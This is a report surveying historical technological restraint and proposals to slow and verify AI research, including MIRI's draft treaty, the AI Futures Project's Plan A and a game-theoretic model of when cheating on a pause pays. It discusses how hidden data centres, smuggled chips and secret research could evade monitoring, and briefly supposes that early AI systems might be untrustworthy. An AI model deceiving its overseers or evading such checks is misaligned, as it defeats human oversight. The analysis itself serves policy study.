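Scientists called for restraint on mirror life before anyone could create it. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, and living things generally use only one form of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

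In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who abandoned her project after studying the risks. The group asked scientists not to create mirror organisms, and funders not to pay for them, unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe.

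CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* (roughly, "Alarm over mirror biology") reports that researchers took the warning seriously. They met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss what to restrict, and a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. However, Huxiu reports that no government has passed a law against the research.

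*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes the case made by scientists who want to ban or heavily restrict mirror life. They have met little opposition to the basic idea. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror life is a very bad idea. But *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) finds that preventing it is harder than one might expect, partly because mirror molecules are useful. For example, they could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

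Scientists disagree about how early to stop research that could lead to a mirror cell. If they could make a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins, they could produce mirror drugs much more cheaply, but they would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Some chemists who work on mirror molecules think it is too soon to restrict such steps. A ban on mirror cells themselves would disrupt very little today, because nobody can make one and no company depends on them. Banning the earlier steps would block more useful work but would be more likely to succeed, because once scientists have everything else they need, a single laboratory might be able to make the cell.

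### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away, for example by spreading tiny particles in the upper atmosphere. Researchers have mostly studied it with computer models. In the 2010s a Harvard team planned an outdoor experiment in which a balloon would release up to two kilograms of mineral dust and measure how it behaved.

The Harvard team set up an independent committee to advise it on whether and how to proceed. In 2021 the team wanted to test the balloon in northern Sweden without releasing anything, but the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and environmental groups objected. They argued that the technology was too dangerous to develop, and that even the prospect of it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. The committee recommended postponing the flight, and the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned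 company that was due to launch the balloon, called it off. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without ever releasing any particles. No law had forbidden the experiment. The members of the UN's biodiversity convention had agreed in 2010 to hold off on geoengineering, but their decision was not binding and made an exception for small scientific studies.

The world gave up some basic data on how the particles behave, and only for a while. In 2025 a British government research agency announced about £57 million for work on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments.

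In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico, without asking the government or setting up any outside review. It sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to offset their emissions. Mexico responded by announcing a ban, and the company moved its launches to the United States. Its releases have been far too small to affect the climate, and lack of money may stop it before regulators do. The company had 13 months of cash left in December 2026, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026).

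Stardust, an Israeli-American company, is much better funded. It has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as its customers (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). In November, researchers, campaigners and funders met behind closed doors in Iceland to discuss the field (Heatmap, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). Public opposition stopped a university that had invited outside scrutiny, while companies carried on without inviting any.

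So far no single company looks able to cool the planet. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's conclusion that rogue actors are unlikely to gain control of the climate. That may not hold for governments. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) finds that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering to gain a strategic edge, and that rules are lagging behind. A country that expected its rivals to develop the technology would have more reason to develop it too than Harvard had.

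### Civil nuclear power

Nuclear power is the largest of these cases, and it was already an established industry when it slowed. In the early 1970s American companies were ordering dozens of reactors a year, but they later cancelled more than 100 of those orders. They cancelled many of them before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive.

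New safety rules then made the remaining reactors slower and costlier to build. Regulators sometimes required changes to half-finished plants, and opponents challenged plants in court. After 1978, the US federal regulator did not approve construction of another reactor until 2012, although nobody had declared a moratorium. This also held back new designs, because engineers had few chances to build and test them.

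Some countries decided against nuclear power. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to switch on a finished nuclear plant. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed its last reactors in 1990. Germany agreed to phase out nuclear power around 2000, postponed the closures in 2010 and brought them forward again after the Fukushima accident in 2011. It shut its last three reactors in April 2023.

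No international agreement required any of this, and other countries expanded nuclear power. France had few fossil fuels, and after the oil crisis of 1973 it built more than 50 reactors, which still supply about two thirds of its electricity. South Korea kept building reactors through the 1980s and 1990s. China now has nearly 60 and is building about 30 more. Worldwide, nuclear power's share of electricity still fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%, so even an uncoordinated slowdown had a large effect.

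Countries that held back nuclear power burned more coal and gas than they otherwise would have, and air pollution from coal kills far more people than nuclear accidents do. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear plant closures after 2011 led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from pollution. They put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, far more than they estimated the country saved by reducing accident risk and waste storage costs.

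Several governments have since changed their minds, including Belgium, which repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025. But a country that stops building reactors loses experienced engineers and suppliers. When the United States started building again, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, two reactors expected to cost about $14 billion ended up costing around $35 billion. The second began commercial operation in 2024, about seven years late.

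## Does the historical record suggest that automated research can be restrained?

People who study the history of technology disagree about what it implies for AI. Some think that if a technology is powerful and profitable enough, somebody always builds it. Others think that restraint is common but overlooked. Both groups cite some of the same cases, including nuclear weapons, nuclear power and human cloning.

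### Are powerful technologies always built?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI able to do every job is inevitable. They compare humanity to a stream that will flow into a valley even if barriers delay it. They run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

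Part of their argument is that each invention depends on earlier ones, and that once those exist, somebody usually takes the next step soon. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. German and British engineers first ran jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

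If several people usually come up with the same invention independently, a company that drops a promising idea only delays it until a rival has the same idea. That is a good reason to doubt that one company can slow AI research alone, but a weaker objection to a joint slowdown, in which rivals hold back too.

People have also overlooked valuable inventions for a long time. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that Alexander Fleming saw in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were then killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, adds in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. Some historians explain this by a lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago replies that people could have pushed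 wheelbarrows. These examples count against a strict law that people develop valuable inventions as soon as they can. But AI is unlikely to be overlooked, since so many companies are already working on it.

Barnett and colleagues accept that people can restrain a technology if something else does nearly the same job. Countries could give up nuclear power because they could burn coal and gas instead, but the great powers kept building nuclear weapons because they had no substitute. They also list bans that failed. Catholic monarchs censored printing but could not stop the spread of Protestantism, and Britain banned the export of industrial machinery but smugglers took the designs abroad.

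Encryption is the example closest to AI research because it also consists of software and ideas. The American government classified encryption as a munition in 1954, so exporting it without permission was a crime. *Restricting dangerous research*, a comparison of past controls on science, describes how this system broke down in the 1990s. Online shops needed strong encryption, and American companies were at a disadvantage because they had to sell weaker versions abroad. Activists printed algorithms in books and on T-shirts, and the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program on the internet. In 1996 a federal court ruled that source code was speech protected by the US constitution, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the controls.

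Training a frontier model takes a data centre, while an encryption program runs on an ordinary computer. But a better training method can spread as easily as an encryption algorithm, and an American law against publishing such a method might fail in court for the same reason as a law against publishing encryption algorithms.

Human cloning looks like an exception to the theory that people build technologies that offer a decisive advantage. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take many decades to give a country any advantage, so its absence after one generation is weak evidence against the theory. Drago objects that this makes their theory impossible to refute, because they can always say that a technology offered a decisive advantage if people built it and too small an advantage if they didn't.

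One way to avoid this problem is to judge a technology's advantage by what governments knew at the time. Governments knew in 1945 that nuclear weapons were extraordinarily powerful, yet most never built any. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them (*Paths Untaken*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). This contradicts the claim that everyone who can build a decisive weapon will do so. However, the United States, the Soviet Union and China all built the bomb, and many of the countries that didn't had a powerful ally to protect them. In AI, the two strongest rivals would have to hold back.

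### Would regulation fail in the end?

Two of the Mechanize authors, Erdil and Besiroglu, had been more cautious two years earlier. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), they asked whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% in a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. They thought regulation was "unlikely" to prevent this, but did not rule it out. They thought regulation had become more plausible over the previous decade, because AI progress had come to depend on huge amounts of compute, which are hard to hide. A frightening accident could also push governments to act.

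Erdil and Besiroglu mainly doubt that restrictions could last, because the rewards for evading or repealing them would be enormous and governments might see better AI as a matter of national security. Training also keeps getting cheaper. They cite estimates, based on image recognition, that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years. If both trends continued for five years, training the same model would cost between 50 and 400 times less, so regulators would have to watch far smaller organisations. Costs could fall much further, since a human brain learns with less energy and data than today's models.

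A slowdown would prevent some of that fall, because it would restrict the research that produces better algorithms. But chip prices could keep falling, and so could the cost of a secret project that ignored the rules.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has been useful but leaky, than like the regulation of nuclear power. They admit there are few precedents, because hardly any technology has had the potential to raise output tenfold. Their nearest example is the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to stop machines and skilled workers from leaving the country, with little success.

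Britain was trying to stop foreigners from copying machines that its own factories were already using. A joint slowdown would delay models that nobody has built yet. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger argues that preventing innovation is much easier than stopping an existing technology from spreading. The British ban is therefore a better guide to whether the United States can keep its AI from China than to whether both countries could agree to slow down.

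Both of these inevitability arguments are compatible with a temporary slowdown. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation could hold growth at its historical rate for several decades, and Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology they cannot give up. If companies waited two years before automating more of their research, both claims could still be true.

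### Is restraint more common than it looks?

Grace thinks that people exaggerate the power of economic incentives. She lists valuable work that people slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including gene editing, nuclear power and much medical research. The US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries often adopt similar limits without a treaty, as they did on cloning.

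She also doubts that restraint always requires people to act against their own interests. Nobody needs a treaty to stop people eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to. Likewise, no treaty would be needed to stop developers building AI if they all believed it was very likely to kill them.

AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, looks for what it calls "resisted technological temptations". In these cases, somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for three of them:

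- **Solar geoengineering** could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- **Nuclear power** could have been worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year to some of the countries that rejected it, and saved 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- **Challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, could have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic, and $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

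People gave up a great deal in these cases, but most of the gains would have gone to people other than those taking the risk. An ethics board that approves a challenge trial may be blamed if a volunteer dies, and gets little credit for the lives the vaccine saves. Most people who die from strep A live in poorer countries and could not pay much for a vaccine. A company that automates AI research, by contrast, can keep the improved model and sell access to it, so it has a stronger incentive to proceed than the total benefit to society would suggest.

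Geoengineering is a stronger example of restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that geoengineering would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring a large country at least tens of billions in benefits. A large country could profit by acting alone, but none has done so, partly because opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented the research that might show it to be safe. However, the benefits would arrive slowly, and a country that waited ten years would not fall behind a rival.

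Medicine is a more direct precedent for controlling research, since regulators supervise drugs long before anyone sells them. The West has sometimes kept its lead despite strict rules. Heninger notes that Russia and China loosened their rules during the pandemic and approved COVID-19 vaccines first, but their vaccines worked less well than Western ones because the best medical research was still in the West. But the leading AI developers are only a few months apart, so a similar difference in rules could let a rival overtake the leader.

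### Why the examples are hard to count

Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens because they remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties much better than plans that were abandoned. For example, Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, proposed a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

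Sometimes that assumption is right, and the people who did not pursue a technology were not resisting an opportunity that they knew to be profitable. Governments gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft partly because of the cost. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but electric cars also had heavy batteries and a short range. In England, investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

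The lists of examples are not random samples. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, but says many need much more study. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes finding cases by brainstorming, searching written work and asking people for suggestions. Cases collected this way can help explain how restraint works, but they can't show how often people manage it, because nobody has counted the temptations people gave in to. Mechanize's list of failed bans can't show this either, because it doesn't count the bans that worked.

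Some apparent successes may be failures that nobody has discovered. For years the Soviet Union seemed to comply with the ban on biological weapons while secretly violating it. *Restricting dangerous research* says that Soviet scientists also did recombinant DNA experiments during the 1974 moratorium, which other accounts describe as universally observed. Secret work on AI would distort the record in the same way, so a lack of reported violations would not show that an agreement to slow down was working.

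It is also unclear how long a delay must last to count as a success. Barnett and colleagues think thirty years without a cloned baby is too short a period to prove much. Dario Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research, so for him a three-year delay would be a success. A two-year delay would barely be noticeable in the history of nuclear power, but AI is developing much faster.

A much longer stop would be harder to maintain. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing for himself, doubts that countries could keep one going for decades, because too many of them could eventually build dangerous AI and any new government might pull out. One version of Maas's essay, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, concludes only that the record should make people "slightly more optimistic" about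 restraint.

### How AI research compares with earlier cases

The table compares nine earlier cases with AI research automation, ordered roughly from those where restraint failed to those where it lasted. The entries are judgements, and nine cases are too few to show which feature matters most.

| Case and result | Size of the reward | Capable actors | Visibility | Substitute | Agreement about the harm | Is a short lead decisive? |
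|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial machinery: British export ban failed | Large | Many | Low | Hand labour, at a higher cost | None | No |
| Strong encryption: American controls failed | Large | Anyone who could program | Low | Weaker encryption | Little | No |
| Biological weapons: banned, but the Soviet Union cheated | Small for nuclear powers | Dozens of states | Low | Other weapons | Strong | No |
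| Nuclear weapons: spread slowed, but arsenals grew | Very large | Dozens of states | High for plants that make bomb material | An ally's protection, for some | Strong | Governments feared so in the 1940s |
| Nuclear power: stalled in many countries | Moderate | Dozens of states | High | Coal and gas | Disputed | No |
| Recombinant DNA: brief pause, then safety rules | Large but distant | A small group of specialists | Moderate | Safer experiments | Uncertain, but taken seriously | Only for scientific credit |
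| Solar geoengineering: little outdoor research | Large for the world, uncertain for a company | Large states | High at full scale | Cutting emissions | Disputed | No |
| CFCs: almost entirely phased out | Moderate | A few large producers | High, through air samples | Yes, within years | Strong by the late 1980s | No |
| Human cloning: no known births | Small | Specialist laboratories | Low before a birth | Other ways to have children | Strong | No |
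| AI research automation: undecided | Enormous | A few frontier companies, with others close behind | High for data centres, low for research | Slower research by people | Disputed | Possibly |

The restraints that lasted best were on human cloning, which few people wanted, and CFCs, which companies learned to replace. Automating AI research differs in both respects, because Anthropic's business plan depends on it and no other method promises the same speed. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI activism*, a forum post about earlier campaigns against technologies, objects that none of those campaigns faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying.

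AI development also brings in revenue quickly. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and made no profit along the way, or when a single institution controlled it. An AI company can sell each model while it works on the next. A commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* contrasts this with nuclear power, arguing that an AI company can train and release a model within a year and recover its costs a few years later.

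The small number of frontier companies is the most encouraging fact for supporters of a slowdown. Four company heads backed a slowdown in September, and their companies make up much of the American frontier. An agreement would still need to include China, where several companies are only months behind. Some of them publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify those models.

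The chip supply is even more concentrated. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Carlsmith thinks this supply chain gives governments leverage, much as the scarcity of bomb material helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. But unlike bomb-grade uranium, AI chips have many ordinary uses, such as running chatbots and scientific simulations, so a government that restricted them too broadly would disrupt many other businesses.

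Chips are also much easier to see than what researchers do with them. A government can find a data centre that trains frontier models, but it would struggle to notice experiments like those in the *TasteVal* study, where each run used a single chip. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that better algorithms would also make any chips that escaped control more powerful.

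Software is easier to copy than any of the weapons in the table. Inspectors can confirm that a country has destroyed a tonne of nerve agent, but they can't easily confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model, and its researchers may still know how to train it again. This is a bigger problem for a rule that tries to withdraw existing models than for one that limits how quickly new ones are developed.

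Agreement about the harm is also weaker than it was for CFCs by the late 1980s. Scientists could measure the hole in the ozone layer, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A disaster might change that. Carlsmith expects political will to grow as AI transforms the world. He cites the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people, as an example of the enormous effort countries can make when they feel threatened. But the Allies were trying to defeat an enemy, and a government that feared a rival's AI as much as they feared Germany might put the same effort into racing that rival.

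The most uncertain entry is whether a short lead would be decisive. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes it more plausible that a leader could pull away. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence. If Reed is right, a country that fell a few months behind could probably recover, so agreeing to wait would be less dangerous.

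The speed of AI progress makes the other difficulties worse. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol unusually quickly, but it still took nine months of detailed talks, and AI models could improve a great deal in that time. The Chemical Weapons Convention took twelve years. Governments would therefore probably have to start preparing an agreement on AI before most of them were convinced they needed one.

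## Could a slowdown be verified and enforced?

Starting early on an agreement would achieve little if nobody could tell whether the parties were keeping it. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country's declared data centres do only what it says they do and that it has no undeclared ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, lists the burden of proving a negative and the conflict between openness and security among the challenges of verification.

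The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that outsiders can monitor large clusters of chips more easily than data or algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into the data centres. Satellites can also help check large sites, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes.

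But a satellite image does not show who is using the computers. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the research group Epoch AI points out that AI companies rent much of their compute, sometimes in secret, and that many smaller sites, each using less than 100 megawatts, could together hold a lot of compute. Smugglers have already moved some chips past existing controls. Epoch AI cites a report that they moved more than $1 billion worth within a few months, and American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips towards China.

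Research is much harder to observe. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the algorithmic improvements used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these improvements using fewer than eight H100 chips or the equivalent. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide.

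The need for compute and rare skills makes research somewhat easier to detect. Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so researchers at the frontier eventually need enough compute to attract attention. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to keep track of. But as AI automates research, a secret project needs fewer of these people, and once models can do the research themselves, it needs only compute. An agreement therefore becomes harder to verify the longer governments wait.

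### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a complete draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) anyone may use to train a model.

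| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23 to train an existing model further | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The treaty would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed, so the largest unmonitored cluster allowed would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations.

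Limits on compute alone would not hold for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations to train today would need fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, few enough that nobody would have to report training it. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines verification, while still allowing safe, specialised work on things like self-driving cars.

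The halt that Scher and colleagues propose is more like a pause of unknown length, because they list possible conditions for lifting it. One is that the field of alignment research has a record of solving its problems over several years. They think this could take decades.

They reply to several objections. One is that a few years might be enough if AI did the alignment research. They answer that the first systems able to help might be too weak to solve the problem or might be untrustworthy, and that relying on them would be an irresponsible gamble. Another objection is that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that a race is worse because it could give between one and ten people control of superintelligence.

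A third objection is that the treaty leaves the world's AI chips in place, so a country that broke it could move quickly. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues kept the chips so that people could keep using today's AI, and they hope that strong verification will make up for having less warning. They also admit that the United States would give up its lead, that the treaty would hurt financial markets and risk leaking sensitive information, and that no government yet has the will to adopt it. They suggest building up to it in stages.

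The draft treaty concentrates on training. Scher and colleagues warned that if models could substantially automate AI research before the treaty began, inspectors would also have to control how people run those models, which would be more intrusive. A year later, Anthropic's models design experiments and write most of the company's code, so a treaty signed now would probably need those controls from the start.

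### Policing research

Scher's 2026 paper covers how to verify compliance with a ban on research, the hardest part of the draft. It lists 28 measures, five of which would prevent or discourage violations rather than detect them. The table gives six of the 28.

| Measure | Nearest existing example | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding and protecting whistleblowers | The US securities regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, over $2 billion since 2010 | Intrudes little, but depends on an insider coming forward |
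| Full-time auditors inside AI companies | Inspectors have worked at every American nuclear plant since 1978 | Companies would probably prefer just to keep records |
| AI that reviews companies' code for banned research | Software that looks for bugs | Inspectors must confirm that every review happened and that the reviewer is reliable |
| Checking training runs for unfamiliar methods | None given | Covers only monitored clusters |
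| Lie detector tests | The CIA and NSA test their staff | Scientists have not established that they work |
| Chips that run only approved models | Copy protection for films and software | Copy protection has a poor record |

Scher thinks that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the best way to find secret projects, and that automated checks would work best at companies that have declared themselves. Checking large training runs for unfamiliar methods is also valuable, because a secret project might develop a better algorithm on a few hidden chips but could not use it on a large monitored cluster without inspectors noticing.

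A narrower rule, such as a speed limit on using new models for AI research, would depend on monitoring what companies ask their models to do. Many companies already scan requests for forbidden uses, and Scher expects adding AI research to the list to be fairly easy. Proving to outsiders that the scan covers everything would be much harder.

Scher guesses that a credibly enforced ban would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mainly because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. If effort fell to 10% and algorithms improved in proportion to effort, MIRI's limits would take about 40 years to become ineffective, instead of four. But with AI doing the work, a small group might get as much done as a whole company does today.

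A government could use these powers against political opponents or legitimate scientists. Scher considers this a major risk, and favours automated checks that involve a human reviewer only when something looks wrong. The paper finds reasons for both optimism and pessimism, and names secret data centres as the hardest problem.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China slow down without stopping. *AI 2040* calls this "Plan A" and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two countries make a deal in 2029, when superintelligence would otherwise be about a year away. They then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, pause in 2035 when models match the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

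The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how verification would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Inspectors would control the supply of new chips at the few factories that make them. They would find existing chips by looking for enormous data centres and following sales records, and each country would move its chips to sites the other could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of chips. It calculates that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to start runaway self-improvement, which is one reason the plan does not try to delay superintelligence for much longer.

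In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Alexander expects it to take a year or two to get ready. Engineers are still testing the main parts. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot on a single rack of chips, and a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes the results, including failures. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, outlines a system that could distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and confirm which model each chip is running.

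Plan A treats research in almost the opposite way to MIRI's treaty. Companies would publish their training methods and experimental results, while customers' conversations would stay private. A METR employee, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks this would make rules far easier to enforce. METR currently has to justify each question it asks a company, and lawyers and press officers review the answers. With open research, outside experts and competitors could examine the methods and results themselves.

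A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that open research could spread an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replies that stopping researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he is open to stricter rules if they have enough support. Another commenter notes that the plan also tries to slow work on algorithms. Open research is still in tension with that aim, because the more companies publish, the more a secret project can do with its hidden 1.5% of chips.

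*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, also argues that China may not want the deal, because it is a rising power and may not expect to lose a race. One of the plan's authors replies that if China does catch up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal. The critique's other objection is that governments could read almost everything people do with AI, since the plan guarantees full privacy for only a small share of the world's compute. The same author replies that the alternatives would be worse for privacy, and that the plan would still work if a much larger share were private.

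Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a more serious objection. Plan A holds back software while countries keep building data centres, so the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, self-improvement that would have taken a year without the added compute could take two weeks, and if it collapsed in 2040, less than a day.

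The AI Futures Project proposes making the growth in compute reversible. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without killing anyone. Each country's chips would also need regular authorization from the other country to keep running. If either country broke the deal, both would lose the compute they had built since signing it.

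Forethought would prefer to stop building data centres and chip factories, and let software improve slowly. It admits that better algorithms leak more easily than chips do, and that bigger models may be a safer way to increase capability than cleverer ones. Its main argument is that this choice is easier to reverse, because governments can start building data centres later but would find it very hard to demolish trillions of dollars' worth.

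The AI Futures Project does not claim that Plan A would be safe. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

### How long could a pause last?

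Gan's model of a leading country and a follower six months behind can also show how long a joint pause might last. The follower's capability rises each month by

own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part is diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader to the follower. In Gan's example, *δ* is 0.106, so diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month. At first, it accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

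A leader that pauses alone for longer than the 12 months the follower needs to catch up would lose its lead, but might win it back. Once in front, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. Even after a 36-month pause, the leader finishes the race first, in month 39.6. The leader could keep its lead throughout by using about 0.9% of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed, but it would eventually have almost no time to respond to a sudden advance.

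If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader lowers it to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. But a joint pause can last longer, and one of 24 months lowers the chance to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the chance of catastrophe is 79% even after a 24-month joint pause, because the follower goes on to develop dangerous AI.

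During a joint pause the gap in capability stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if its secret programme started at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it started after a year and 5.74 months if it started after two. The leader would have the same amount of time to discover the programme and respond.

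To find out when cheating pays, Gan gives each country a score for every outcome:

- 3.2 if it cheats and the other side does not respond in time
- 2.5 if both keep the pause
- 1 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other side cheats

If monitors find a secret programme in time, the other side restarts and both countries race. Monitors make *m* discoveries a month on average, at a cost to each country of 27*m*. A cheat that needs *w* months to catch up goes undiscovered with probability *e*^(−*mw*), so keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

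1 + 2.2 × *e*^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5

This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Keeping the pause is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, and *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that rate, *w* must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

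The table shows how this date changes when one input changes.

| Change to the example | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12 | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12 | 13.79 | Cannot start |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 12 | 5.44 | 25.5 |
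| The leader needs two months to restart | 12 | 8.89 | 10.9 |
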